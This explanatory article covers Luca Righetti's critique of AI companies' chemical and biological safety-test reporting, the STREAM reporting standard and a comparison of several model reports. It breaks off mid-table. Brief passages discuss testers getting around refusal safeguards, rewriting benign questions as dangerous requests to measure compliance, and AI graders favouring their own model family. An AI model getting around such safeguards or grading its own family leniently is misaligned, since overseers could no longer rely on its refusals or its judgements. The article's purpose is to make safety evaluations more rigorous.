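# Luca Righetti on transparency and verification in AI companies' safety reporting

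## Who Luca Righetti is and what he finds missing in companies' safety reports

Luca Righetti is a senior research fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research organisation, where he leads a team that studies the national security risks of advanced AI systems. Part of his work concerns the safety documents that AI companies publish alongside new models. Since 2024 he has argued that outside readers often cannot tell whether the conclusions in these documents follow from the evidence presented, because companies leave out details that readers would need.

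Before joining GovAI, he worked at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, the UK government's Office for AI and Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, according to his GovAI staff page, *Luca Righetti*. He also collaborates with METR, a research non-profit that assesses whether AI systems could cause catastrophes. In his profile for MATS, a programme in which he mentors researchers, also titled *Luca Righetti*, he says he helps METR "improve the rigor of system cards and evals". Much of his other research is about threats such as bioterrorism, bomb plots and cybercrime, and how much AI might add to them. This shows in his criticism of safety tests, where he tends to start with what an attacker would need and then ask whether the test measures it.

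### What hangs on a test result

A model report, which companies also call a "model card" or "system card", is the public document in which a developer describes its safety testing of a model. Righetti is interested in dangerous capability evaluations, which test whether a model can do something that would help cause serious harm. Many of these are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of scored questions or tasks. Each test is based on a threat model, which describes who might cause the harm, how they would do it, and how the model would help them. One threat model that recurs in model reports is a novice trying to make a biological weapon, with an AI model providing the laboratory coaching the novice lacks.

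Companies run such tests largely because they have said they will. Most leading developers state in their own safety policies which capabilities would require them to add which safeguards. Test results contribute to a rating, which determines what the company has to do before release.

OpenAI's release of its o1-preview model in September 2024 shows how this works. OpenAI rated each model low, medium, high or critical in several areas of risk, including chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI (2024) explained in the model report that it could deploy a model only if the rating was "medium" or below once safeguards were in place. For these weapons, "medium" meant that the model gave meaningful help to experts, and "high" meant that it gave such help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory undergraduate biology course. OpenAI rated o1-preview "medium". If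 it had concluded that the model could also give novices meaningful help, its policy would have required enough extra safeguards to bring the rating back down before deployment.

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, made the opposite decision about a similar threshold in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-3, as a precaution. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* quotes the company's stated reason, that "clearly ruling out ASL-3 risks is not possible". Nobody had shown that the model was dangerous, but Anthropic could no longer show that it wasn't, which was enough under its policy to apply the stricter safeguards.

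OpenAI still links its safeguards to test results. Its 2026 *GPT-5.6 August update* reports that neither of the models it covers reached the "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and gives this as the reason for keeping the existing GPT-5.6 safeguards.

### When a bad score is good news

In August 2024, a few weeks before the o1-preview release, Righetti pointed out in *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* (2024) that a model that fails these tests is probably safe, but one that passes may or may not be dangerous, because the tests are much easier than the harmful tasks people fear. A model that answers hard biology questions has shown knowledge, but making anything in a laboratory also takes planning, adapting a procedure to local conditions and a lot of manual practice, and a novice may not even know what to ask.

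He applied this reasoning to o1-preview in November 2024, in a post for the blog *Planned Obsolescence*. OpenAI had not finished the hands-on laboratory study that would have addressed the novice question directly, so it relied on written tests as proxies. Righetti's question was what a proxy has to look like before it can support the sentence "this model cannot meaningfully help a novice". Set out in steps, the argument runs:

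1. The test is clearly easier than helping a novice with the real task, so any model that could do the real task would also do well on the test.
2. The model clearly does badly on the test.
3. Therefore the model cannot do the real task.

The logic is valid, since someone who cannot clear a one-metre bar will not clear two metres. But it depends on two premises, that the test is easier than the real task and that the model fails it. A test may be hard for reasons unrelated to the threat, in which case a model can fail it and still give a novice all the advice that matters. If the model does well, the argument doesn't establish whether it is safe or dangerous.

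The word "clearly" matters in both premises. A benchmark score depends on the prompts, tools and computing time the testers gave the model, and may understate what the model could do with a better set-up. In Righetti's example, from cybersecurity, a Google team connected GPT-4 Turbo to specialised debugging tools months after its release and raised its score on one benchmark from roughly 5–25% to 75–100%, depending on the task. A better set-up could also turn a narrow failure into a pass. To judge whether a failure is narrow or wide, a reader also needs a comparison, and the natural one is how well human experts do on the same questions.

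### ProtocolQA

The clearest case in the o1-preview report is ProtocolQA, a benchmark from FutureHouse, an organisation that builds AI for science. Open Philanthropy, Righetti's employer at the time, had funded it. OpenAI used 108 of its multiple-choice questions, in which the model has to choose how to fix a mistake in a published laboratory procedure.

Righetti granted that answering these questions is easier than guiding a novice through an experiment. They involve some of the troubleshooting that makes laboratory work difficult, but they are multiple choice. A clear failure would therefore have been solid evidence for OpenAI's conclusion. He had used FutureHouse's early results this way in his August post, where he said that models were then well below the level of PhD researchers and that a company could take some comfort from that. He then asked what a company should conclude if a model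 passed the following year.

It took about three weeks. OpenAI reported 57% for its older model GPT-4o, and Righetti quoted 74.5% for a near-final version of o1-preview. (The order of the bars in OpenAI's chart suggests that 74.5% belongs to a version without the full safety training and that the near-final release version scored 73.1%. The difference does not affect his argument.) The final model scored 81%. The benchmark's creators reported that human experts with internet access had scored about 79%, a figure OpenAI did not include in its report.

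Comparison with the human score shows that the model did not clearly fail. On 108 questions, the difference between 79% and 81% is about two questions, which is too small to claim that o1-preview beat the experts, but it was certainly not far behind them. It was also unclear whether the model had internet access during the test, as the experts did. If it didn't, it might have scored higher with a browser, or with the help of a novice who could look things up and check the answers.

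Righetti showed that OpenAI's conclusion did not follow from this evidence, not that o1-preview could have helped a novice build a weapon. A harmless model can score well on an easy test, and OpenAI's "medium" rating may well have been correct. OpenAI had written that creating a biological threat "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". One could defend this as a general point about what text can teach, and Righetti's own remarks about manual practice lend it some support, but ProtocolQA adds no evidence for it. One reader of the August post also called the lack of hands-on skill "a very thin line of defense", since plenty of people have worked in a laboratory or could pay someone to teach them the basics. Righetti himself said he could not tell whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of "high" risk, and that he was not sure OpenAI could either.

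OpenAI changed the test soon afterwards. Its *o1 System Card* (2024), published in December for the full o1 model, reports results on a version of ProtocolQA with open-ended questions instead of multiple choice and a new human baseline from 19 PhD scientists. The median expert scored 42% and the experts' consensus answers scored 57%. Every model fell below both, and the rating stayed at "medium". This is much closer to what the rule-out argument requires, because readers can now see that the models failed and what they were compared against. But each increase in difficulty makes it less obvious that the test is still easier than the real task, though the new version probably is. The report came only two weeks after Righetti's post, so OpenAI had probably begun recruiting its experts before he published, and the change is weak evidence that outside criticism caused it.

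OpenAI replaced the policy behind this episode in April 2025, when it released o3 and o4-mini as the first models under Version 2 of its framework, and far stronger models have followed. But the same two premises still apply to any report in which a developer cites a low score as reassurance.

### The cost of being checkable

Righetti could do this analysis only because OpenAI had published its scores, named its benchmarks and stated its conclusion. He fairly acknowledged this in the post, credited the team responsible, and noted that other companies disclosed much less about their methods, which made their claims harder to check. But this kind of scrutiny gives companies an awkward incentive to publish less, because a two-paragraph report draws complaints about its brevity and gives critics too little for a detailed rebuttal.

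Fortune (2025) raised the same worry after Anthropic published unflattering findings about the behaviour of Claude Opus 4, suggesting that other companies might respond by disclosing less. Some companies were already disclosing little that spring. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety results, and Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* observed that in the meantime it was unclear whether Google had done any safety testing. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 with no model report, on the grounds that it was not a frontier model. Both releases came before the Claude report, so they cannot have been a reaction to it, and we can only guess whether fear of criticism played any part.

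The broader trend is unclear. Stanford (2025) reported that AI companies averaged 40 out of 100 on that year's Foundation Model Transparency Index, a marked decline from the year before. But the index also covers subjects such as training data and environmental impact, so the lower average does not necessarily mean that reporting on dangerous capabilities got worse. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, looked only at chemical and biological testing and had the impression that model reports had become more detailed over time. They called it an impression because they had examined only three reports from three companies.

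### Why publish at all

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) make the fullest case for disclosure in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, which proposes a reporting standard of 28 criteria and has Righetti as its corresponding author. They argue that governments and other outsiders need the evidence behind a safety claim to avoid both excessive and insufficient caution. Righetti had stressed in August 2024 that too much caution also does harm, because locking down a model or pausing development hurts the company and everyone who would have benefited from the product. A score of 81% on a biology test could easily alarm a reader who does not know how much the test differs from the real task. Good reporting would give the human score and explain that difference. The stakes are highest when a company releases a model's weights for anyone to download, since it often cannot reverse that decision.

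There is also a scientific argument. Dangerous capability testing is a young field, and according to McCaslin and colleagues, the people who do it often work under intense time pressure, which makes mistakes more likely. Model reports tend to look like scientific papers but often lack the basic details of method that other researchers need to find errors or repeat the work. ProtocolQA is a small example of what review can add, since looking up the benchmark's original paper was enough to change the meaning of the result.

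The authors then give good and bad examples from other fields. Medicine has the CONSORT guidelines, which specify what researchers must report about a clinical trial, and social scientists have adopted preregistration, recording their hypotheses and methods before they see the data. Among the bad examples, Volkswagen manipulated the emissions tests of its diesel cars, and the drug company Merck obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years while the drug put patients at cardiovascular risk. The tobacco industry used flawed research to promote its products as safe.

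The medical comparison is the more useful of the two. In both drug trials and AI testing, the organisation running the test often profits from a favourable result, and a checklist makes omissions easy to spot. But CONSORT was developed for randomised trials, whose strengths and weaknesses researchers understand well. AI testing has no equally well-understood design yet, and a company could report a poor test in perfect detail. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that not all lessons from other fields will carry over, and that their standard is for judging the reporting, not the quality of the tests or the safety of the model.

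The Volkswagen and Merck cases are less similar. Both companies deceived the public, whereas no one has shown that OpenAI concealed anything in the o1-preview case. OpenAI published its own score, and the missing expert score was in a public paper. The scandals illustrate what can happen when a seller controls the evidence about its own product. They are a weaker argument for a reporting checklist, because a company willing to falsify its measurements can fill in the checklist with false numbers. Catching this would take someone outside the company with access to the tests.

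## The STREAM reporting standard: what a report should disclose

STREAM (A Standard for Transparently Reporting Evaluations in AI Model Reports) addresses incomplete reporting rather than fraud. A company may test its model honestly and still leave out what a reader needs to interpret the results. McCaslin and colleagues published version 1 in August 2025. The eight authors include researchers from GovAI, METR, Stanford and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation that makes some of the benchmarks AI companies use.

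The standard grew out of the checklist behind Righetti's November 2024 post on o1-preview, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear* (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). The three lead authors each extended the checklist separately, then merged their drafts and sought comments from 23 outside experts in government, civil society, academia and AI companies. Five people tested a near-final version by scoring two recent model reports, and the authors clarified the wording in response.

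STREAM was drafted to meet four goals that are hard to meet together. It should prevent companies from complying superficially, require little extra work from them, avoid making them publish anything hazardous or proprietary, and let different graders reach similar results.

### How the grading works

Version 1 has 28 criteria in six categories. Some are alternatives, so they never all apply to a single test. For example, a report on a multiple-choice test needs no information about graders, and only 20 criteria apply if the test has a human baseline.

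Each criterion has a minimum requirement and a longer list for full credit. A report gets 0 points if it misses the minimum, 0.5 if it meets it, and 1 if it also provides all or most of the rest. Graders score each test separately, except on the last five criteria, which they apply once to the whole report. According to STREAM, a report gives outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The half points recognise companies that made a good-faith effort.

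The information must also appear in the model report itself. Under this rule, OpenAI would have got no credit for the expert score on ProtocolQA published in the benchmark's paper. Most readers of a model report will not look up that paper, even though it is easy to find, and STREAM is meant to put the evidence in one place. A company can leave out sensitive details without losing points if an independent party attests to having seen them.

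### Threat relevance

The company must first state which capability each test measures and which threat model it informs. It must describe the type of attacker, the general type of weapon and the help the AI would give. In one of the paper's invented examples, the attackers are a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate science degree. For full credit, the company also explains why the test is a suitable measure and how it differs from real conditions. Without that explanation, a reader could easily mistake a score on general virology questions for a measure of weapons-making ability.

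The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, takes a more guarded approach in its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers* (2025), which reserves "fully specified" threat models for trusted networks. This may be compatible with STREAM, which accepts descriptions as general as "novices" and "known agents".

The company must also publish a sample question and answer, with sensitive parts removed if necessary. Readers cannot tell from a test's title alone whether the model had to recall a fact or work out a whole procedure.

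The criterion on thresholds is the closest to Righetti's argument about o1-preview. A rule-out threshold is a score below which a test counts as strong evidence that a model lacks a capability of concern. At minimum, the company must state whether the test could provide strong evidence for or against the capability, or that the test played no part in the risk assessment. For full credit, the company must give the threshold, explain why it chose that number, and say whether it did so before or after running the test.

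In the paper's example, a developer sets the threshold at 60% on a multiple-choice test of laboratory troubleshooting, because novices with a science background scored 60%. Answering these questions is probably much easier than helping with real laboratory work, so a model that scores below the novices is very unlikely to give expert-level help. A score of 60% or more is only minor evidence that the model can give such help, and the developer would then have to test further.

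Without a stated threshold, readers may take a high score as proof of danger, or be reassured by a low score on a test that could never have ruled out danger. It also matters when the threshold is set, because a company that has already seen a score of 62% will be tempted to argue for a threshold of 65%.

### Test construction and grading

This is the largest category, with nine criteria, though six apply only when a human or an AI model grades written answers. The company must give the number of questions and, if it used only part of a longer test, explain how it chose them. The test in the paper's example has 48 questions, so each is worth about two percentage points, and a reader who knows this will give little weight to a three-point lead.

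The company must also describe the answer format and any departure from the method the test's designers recommend. Multiple-choice questions can contain clues to the right answer, and a model that does well on them may do poorly when it has to write its own answers. Readers who don't know the format changed may compare scores that are not comparable.

The remaining criteria cover the answer key and the graders. A faulty answer key can keep scores well below 100% no matter how good the models get, and a reader could mistake that ceiling for a limit on the models' ability. Human graders may disagree, so the company should give their qualifications and how often they agreed. If an AI model did the grading, the company should name it and state whether anyone checked its grades against those of human experts. McCaslin and colleagues cite evidence that AI graders can recognise answers from their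 own model family and mark them more generously.

### Elicitation and mitigations

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. Too little of it can make a capable model score badly, as in the GPT-4 Turbo example.

To meet the minimum, a company must describe its prompts and how it sampled the model's answers. It must also state whether the model had tools, such as web search, or scaffolding, which is software that helps a model work through a task in steps. Full credit requires much more detail, including the limits on computing time and, where possible, examples of the prompts. STREAM justifies this by citing earlier research in which single techniques, such as giving a model tools, raised its scores enough to rival those of significantly larger models. A reader therefore learns very little from a phrase like "custom fine-tuning" unless the company also describes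 the data and method.

The company must also identify the version of the model it tested, which may be earlier and weaker than the public one, and any mitigations (safeguards such as refusal training or content filters) that were active. Mitigations can lower a test score, because a model that refuses a question gets no credit for knowing the answer. A reader might then conclude that the model lacks knowledge that an attacker could still extract by getting around the safeguards. The company should therefore state whether its testers tried to get around them, how hard they tried, and how much refusals affected the result.

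Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, similarly argued in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should always report results both with and without mitigations. They found that most companies reported only one or the other. Results without mitigations show how much harm could result if the safeguards fail, and results with them show whether the safeguards work.

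They tried this on four models. They had no access to versions without safeguards, so they estimated each model's underlying knowledge with chemistry questions harmless enough not to trigger a refusal. Then they rewrote the questions as realistic dangerous requests and counted how often the models complied. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both scored 70–75% on the harmless questions, but GPT-4o complied with 50% of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. They call this a proof of concept, since their cut-offs for "high" knowledge and compliance were arbitrary, and the models are now old. But the knowledge test alone would have made GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky wherever the cut-offs were set.

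STREAM is less strict here. McCaslin and colleagues agree that testing a model both with and without safeguards is ideal, but their criteria mostly require companies to state which version they tested. They note that removing safeguards does not always raise the score. On two of OpenAI's chemical and biological tests of o1, the version with safeguards did better, possibly because the extra training that stops a model refusing also makes it slightly worse at other things. So a company that tests only the version without safeguards may still underestimate the model.

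### Model performance

Three criteria cover the scores. The company should report the average and, where it matters, the highest score, along with a measure of uncertainty and the number of times it ran the test. An average can hide occasional dangerous answers, and one such answer may be all an attacker needs. The uncertainty shows whether a gap between two models could be due to chance.

The company must also report results under other test conditions, or state that it did not try any. For full credit under the paper's detailed rubric, it must also confirm whether the report includes the highest score it got under any condition. This makes it harder for a company to run a test under several conditions and publish only the most reassuring result.

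### Baselines

STREAM requires a company to report a human baseline, meaning people's scores on the same test, or explain why it has none. For a baseline, the company must give the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, how long they had and what resources they could use. For full credit, it must also describe how it recruited and motivated them.

These details matter because "expert" is vague and people can underperform for the same reasons as models. If the experts were rushed or badly paid, their score will be too low and the model will look more dangerous than it is. An unusually strong group of experts can cause the opposite mistake, because a worrying model could still score below them.

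Small groups also give imprecise results. In the paper's example, 15 experts average 62%, with a 95% confidence interval from 51.7% to 72.3%. A model that scored 55% would be below the average but within that interval, so its score would not show that it was clearly worse than the experts.

A company may reasonably have no human baseline, for example because recruiting people would raise legal problems or because weaker models already beat the experts easily. It then needs another comparison, such as a level of concern chosen by a panel of specialists. A developer whose model is not at the frontier can instead show that it scores below a more capable model. Comparisons between models carry a risk that STREAM calls "ratcheting", where each new model looks only slightly better than the last and nobody notices how capable the models have become.

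### Interpretation of results

The last category has five criteria, which cover the step from scores to a decision. Righetti found the gap in the o1-preview report at this step.

The company must state its conclusion about the model's capabilities or risk and how that conclusion affected its decisions. For full credit, it must also explain which tests counted most and what other evidence it used. Otherwise, readers of a report with a dozen tests can assume that all twelve support the conclusion, when the company may have relied on two and ignored the rest.

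The company must also give a falsification condition, a result that would have led it to a different conclusion, in particular a higher risk rating. In the paper's example, the developer lists five possible warning signs, including the model beating the average expert on at least two benchmarks, and would raise the rating if three of them appeared. It had shared this list with the British and American government AI institutes before testing. Without such a condition, readers cannot tell whether any result would have changed the company's conclusion.

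Companies may object that they weigh evidence as a whole and cannot reduce the decision to a formula. Reed and colleagues accept that this can be reasonable in such a young field, but suggest that companies publish an indicative list of results that would point to a higher risk, which they could still revise. This seems a fair compromise, because a company that departs from its list then has to explain why, and that explanation is more useful to readers than a promise to consider everything.

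The third criterion requires the company to forecast how the model's performance might improve over the next three to six months as people find better ways to use it, and what this would mean for the model's risk level. If anyone can download the model, the forecast must also cover the next 12 to 24 months. Without a forecast, readers might treat a test result as a permanent fact about the model.

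Companies must also disclose how long the relevant staff had to consider the results before deployment. Press accounts of past releases describe periods of days or even hours, and readers cannot tell this from a polished report.

Finally, the company must state whether there were notable uncertainties or disagreements about the results and, for full credit, how it dealt with them. In the paper's example, three of eight safety team members disagree with the majority. Such a disclosure would be very informative, but few companies seem likely to volunteer it, and outsiders would rarely know if a company had withheld it.

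### A worked example

The following scores, which McCaslin and colleagues invented for one imaginary model under different test conditions, show how several of these disclosures work together.

| Test conditions | Average score (95% confidence interval) | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 47.3% (42.1–52.5%) | 68.8% |
| More scaffolding | 52.6% (47.9–57.3%) | 71.2% |
| More scaffolding, higher resource limits, best of five attempts | 63.7% (58.9–68.5%) | 81.9% |

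Suppose the 60% rule-out threshold from the earlier example applies to this test. McCaslin and colleagues give the threshold and the scores separately and do not make this comparison. The standard score of 47.3% is well below 60%, so the developer would conclude that the model lacks the capability. With more scaffolding and resources, the same model scores 63.7%, so the developer would have to test further. A reader who saw only the first score would be misled, even though it is correct.

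The higher score is "best of five", meaning that the model answers five times and only the best answer counts. In the paper's sample description of this method, the testers pick the highest-scoring answer, but a novice in a laboratory would have no way to grade the answers. Some of the increase may therefore overstate how much the model would help in practice. The confidence interval also extends slightly below 60%. Even so, a score of 63.7% is not the clear failure needed to rule out a capability.

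Even the standard test is less reassuring than it looks, because the highest score was 68.8%. The paper's threshold example does not specify whether 60% applies to the average or to the best run, and the choice changes the conclusion here. A company that sets a threshold should therefore state which score it applies to. Another example in the paper is a forecast that users will improve a model's performance by a factor of about 1.3 within three or four months, which would raise 47.3% to just over 61%, also above the threshold.

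### What a good grade does not guarantee

The most serious objection to STREAM is that it assesses how well a company reports its tests, not how good the tests are. A company could choose an irrelevant benchmark, set an indefensible threshold of 95%, describe both in full and get excellent marks. On some criteria, it can even get full credit for work it did not do. For example, a company that tested its model under only one set of conditions can get full credit by saying so and explaining why.

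McCaslin and colleagues concede the point, but answer that full reporting lets outside experts find the flaws. I think this is right, but it only works if qualified people read the reports and nobody treats a high grade as a safety rating. The second condition worries me more, because people repeat a simple grade much more often than its caveats.

The authors' main defence against superficial compliance is to ask concrete questions. For example, they ask whether anyone independently reviewed a test's answer key, because a vague question about how the company developed the test would invite a vague answer. This helps, but some criteria apply only "where applicable", and the authors acknowledge that outsiders often won't be able to tell when a company has skipped one. Grading also still requires judgement, which Reed and colleagues found unavoidable when they applied the detailed rubric. They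 thought reasonable people could disagree with some of their grades.

Companies may also find the standard a burden. The authors reply that it mainly asks for a clear account of work a company has already done, that many criteria need only a few sentences, and that their three-page template could save time. Outside firms that run tests for a company can fill in the parts they know best. I find this convincing about the work of writing a report, but producing good evidence can be expensive. At the rates in the paper's baseline example, 15 experts working the full eight hours would cost $24,000 before bonuses for a single test. STREAM allows a company to give cost as its reason for having no human baseline, but a company that takes the standard seriously will feel some pressure to pay for one.

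### Beyond chemical and biological benchmarks

Version 1 of STREAM covers only ChemBio benchmarks, because benchmarks are common in model reports and there seems to be more agreement about dangerous capability levels in chemistry and biology than in many other areas. According to the paper, extending the standard to cybersecurity or AI self-improvement would probably be relatively straightforward.

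Nobody appears to have published such an extension, or a second version, as of October 2026. Several related efforts exist, but none replaces a STREAM for other dangerous capabilities. GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends that companies report how well their safeguards work, including how often the safeguards block harmless requests, for each major way they offer a model. For AI tests in general, *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government department ISED, recommends stating a test's purpose and documenting its methods. *Evaluation Cards* describes a tool for finding gaps in reporting across 635 benchmarks and 5,816 models.

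STREAM offers preliminary guidance on human uplift studies, in which people attempt a difficult task with and without AI help. These studies can resemble the real threat much more closely than a benchmark can, and they matter more as models reach top scores on existing tests. The guidance draws on interviews with people who have run such studies, and most of it concerns ways the results can mislead.

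One difficulty is that researchers cannot ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they use a harmless substitute task that may be easier or harder. A study that lasts a few days may also miss what a determined novice could learn in months. Many of the interviewees were very doubtful about studies in which participants only write a plan, because a good plan may be weak evidence of what someone could carry out.

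Uplift studies can't recruit real terrorists, and substitutes such as company employees or people with security clearances may know far more than the attackers in the threat model. The studies are also expensive, which keeps them small, and a small study can easily miss a real effect. A company that reports "no significant uplift" should therefore state how large an effect its study could have detected.

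The comparison between the groups can also be skewed. Participants assigned to work without AI may use a chatbot at home, get AI-written answers from a search engine or talk to someone in the other group. All of these would tend to make the AI look less helpful than it is. So would giving the AI to people who don't know how to use it well, or leaving on safeguards that an attacker could remove. STREAM recommends that companies report whom they recruited, what training and AI models the participants had, whether safeguards were on, and what they did to prevent cheating. For the rest, it refers readers to existing guidelines for clinical trials, where researchers have dealt with many of the same problems for decades.

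## Comparing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by the same criteria

A shared standard also lets readers compare companies. Two reports are comparable only if they give the same details about the same version of a test. If one company's model scores 60% and another's scores 45%, the second model may be weaker, or its developer may have used harder questions, a stricter answer format or fewer tools.

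Small differences in how a test is set up can affect a score. In October 2026 OpenAI lowered one biology score in its report on GPT-6 Astra from 61.6% to 59.2%. According to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026), Astra had been able to search the web during the test, while the models it was compared with had not. Comparing one company's reports over time is also difficult. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that readers should generally not compare its safety scores directly with those in earlier reports, because graders, datasets and policies change.

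### Grading three reports from spring 2025

In October 2025 Reed and colleagues applied STREAM to OpenAI's report on o3 (dated 16 April 2025), Anthropic's on Claude Opus 4 (22 May) and Google DeepMind's on Gemini 2.5 Pro (27 June). All three came out before STREAM, so the companies could not have been trying to meet it. Reed and colleagues chose one public report on a frontier model from each of three companies that had promised to test for chemical and biological risks. Some other developers had published no report on their flagship model, or too little about these tests to grade, so the sample probably makes the industry look more open than it was.

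Two of the authors graded most tests independently and wrote a short rationale for each judgement. Only one of them made the first assessment of the Gemini report, because time was short. All three authors then discussed every judgement and settled the few remaining disagreements by majority vote. They sent the results to the companies' safety teams and considered any objections before finalising the grades.

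Of the 23 criteria in the paper's count, at least one report partly met 16 and at least one fully met eight. None of the reports met the other seven. Individual tests did much worse than this combined result:

| Model report | Test | Criteria partly or fully met |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | ProtocolQA, open-ended | 11 of 20 |
| o3 | Long-form biorisk questions | 8 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4 | LAB-Bench questions (best result in this report) | 11 of 23 |
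| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Virology and weapons-proxy questions (best results in this report) | 5 of 19 |

The paper doesn't explain why it counts 23 criteria when STREAM has 28. It probably counts only one set of grader criteria (three for human graders or three for AI graders) and one set of baseline criteria (three with a human baseline or two without). But this doesn't explain every total in the table. OpenAI's ProtocolQA has a total of 20, but its open-ended questions need a grader, so 22 or 23 criteria should apply. The difference between 11 of 20 and 11 of 23 therefore doesn't mean much, though Google's 5 of 19 is clearly lower.

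The authors conclude from the gap between 11 and 16 that a company could improve its report considerably by copying what its competitors already publish, and that it would be hard to argue those details are too sensitive or too expensive to include.

### One virology test in three reports

All three companies used some version of SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. Although this should be the easiest test to compare, only Google gave labelled confidence intervals, and only OpenAI and Anthropic gave the scores of human experts. OpenAI and Google had also used an early version with slightly different questions.

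OpenAI had the model choose a single correct answer to each question, and o3 scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio later recommended a harder format, in which the model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. When it tested both models this way, o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%. A reader who saw only OpenAI's results would reasonably conclude that its models had stopped improving at virology.

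Reed and colleagues suggest that both models may have reached the ceiling of the easier format, which would have hidden the improvement. The harder format leaves much less room for lucky guesses, because ten true-or-false statements have more than a thousand possible combinations of answers. SecureBio also ran the second test itself, on a slightly different set of questions, so the format may not account for the whole change.

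OpenAI stated which format it had used, and SecureBio published its recommendation only after the o3 report came out. But readers lacked an explanation of how the format might affect the result, such as the clear one OpenAI gave for its open-ended version of ProtocolQA.

### Missing expert scores and a private test

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models. Readers could see that it did somewhat better than its predecessors, but not whether any of them were good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added expert scores from published papers to Google's chart; as with o1-preview, the missing numbers were already public. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

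The authors acknowledge in the caption that their improved chart compares the experts' scores on the harder format of the virology test with Gemini's score on the easier one. The experts averaged 22.1% on the harder format, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), and would almost certainly have done better on the easier format, which requires only one correct answer. The chart therefore exaggerates Gemini's advantage on that test. The other five comparisons don't have this problem, so the general point still holds, but the "three of six" count is less reliable than it looks.

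Anthropic's report on Opus 4 includes a private test of 33 "bioweapons knowledge questions". The report says they cover "specific steps of the weaponization pathway", but not whether the model had to recall facts or work out a plan. A high score would be much more worrying if the questions required planning. Outsiders cannot look up a private test, so they would have learned a lot from even one partly redacted question.

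### What none of the reports contained

No report gave an example question from any test (criterion 1.iii in STREAM's table, although the paper's text also calls it 1.i and 1.ii). Companies may fear that published questions will help an attacker or that future models will learn the test from them. Reed and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details such as the name of a pathogen, as OpenAI did in an earlier biological risk study. The concern about future models is a good reason to withhold a whole test, but a weak reason to withhold a single question.

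Full details of elicitation (criterion 3.iii) are harder to publish because they might show attackers how to get more out of a model and may be commercially valuable. The paper suggests that an independent party could attest that the testing followed good practice. Readers would have to trust that party's judgement, but they would no longer depend entirely on the company's.

The reports also lacked concrete falsification conditions (criterion 6.ii), though OpenAI used "indicative thresholds" internally and Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests. Anthropic did not explain how its thresholds combined, so readers could not tell how many a model had to cross before Anthropic would raise its risk rating. The paper proposes an indicative list of warning signs, which would fill this gap.

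### How far to trust the comparison

Three reports from one spring can't show how the industry generally reports its tests, or how these companies do it now. The comparison also covers only ChemBio benchmarks. Anthropic's report described a controlled trial of whether AI helped people plan to acquire biological weapons. McCaslin and colleagues say such trials can provide valuable information, but this one earned no credit because STREAM does not yet grade them.

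All three graders had helped write STREAM, so they understood the criteria well but were unlikely to question whether these were the right ones. Review by the companies could correct factual mistakes but would not remove this bias. The counts also treat all criteria equally, so a report could meet most of them and still omit a fact that would change a reader's mind.

Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, had already criticised the same three companies without using STREAM. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published in June, Stein-Perlman (2025) concluded that the companies' results mostly did not justify their conclusions.

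OpenAI had written that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. But o3 did well on all four biology tests Stein-Perlman examined, matching or beating the expert baseline on three, and OpenAI did not explain why these scores fell short of the dangerous level. Google said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not "consistently or completely" help with the key stages, and supported this with six multiple-choice tests. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether Google thought the model was weaker than an expert or safe even if stronger. Anthropic stressed that Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Opus 4, was less capable than Opus 4, but that does not establish that Sonnet 4 was safe.

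One of his observations also shows the limits of grading by checklist, since the best-documented test in a report may be one the company no longer relies on. In its report on the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic called its LAB-Bench test saturated and no longer valid for ruling out risk. It did not repeat this warning in the Claude 4 report, yet the Opus 4 report scored highest on STREAM for LAB-Bench.

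Stein-Perlman also thought that companies were underestimating their models through poor elicitation. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it at about 0.72 by counting several attempts instead of one. Anthropic scored Claude Sonnet 3.6 at 0.21 on some AI research tasks on which METR had got 0.51, though Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. He admits that he cherry-picked such cases because there was too little public information for a systematic analysis, so they show how large the error can be but not how common it is.

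According to both his critique and the STREAM comparison, companies did not say clearly what results would change their conclusions, so this finding is less likely to be a product of STREAM's rubric. Stein-Perlman is more pessimistic about what better reports would achieve, because he doubts that test results have much effect on companies' decisions. However, test results did affect Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Opus 4, for example.

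### OpenAI's reporting in 2026

OpenAI published its GPT-5.6 report in July 2026, and it is better on several of these points. It covers three models and compares each of four tests of help to novices with human experts:

| Test | Experts | Threshold | Best GPT-5.6 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting, all correct answers required | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.5% |
| ProtocolQA, open-ended | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 43.5% |
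| Tacit knowledge, multiple choice | Experts' most common answers | 80% | 84.1%, counting refusals as correct |
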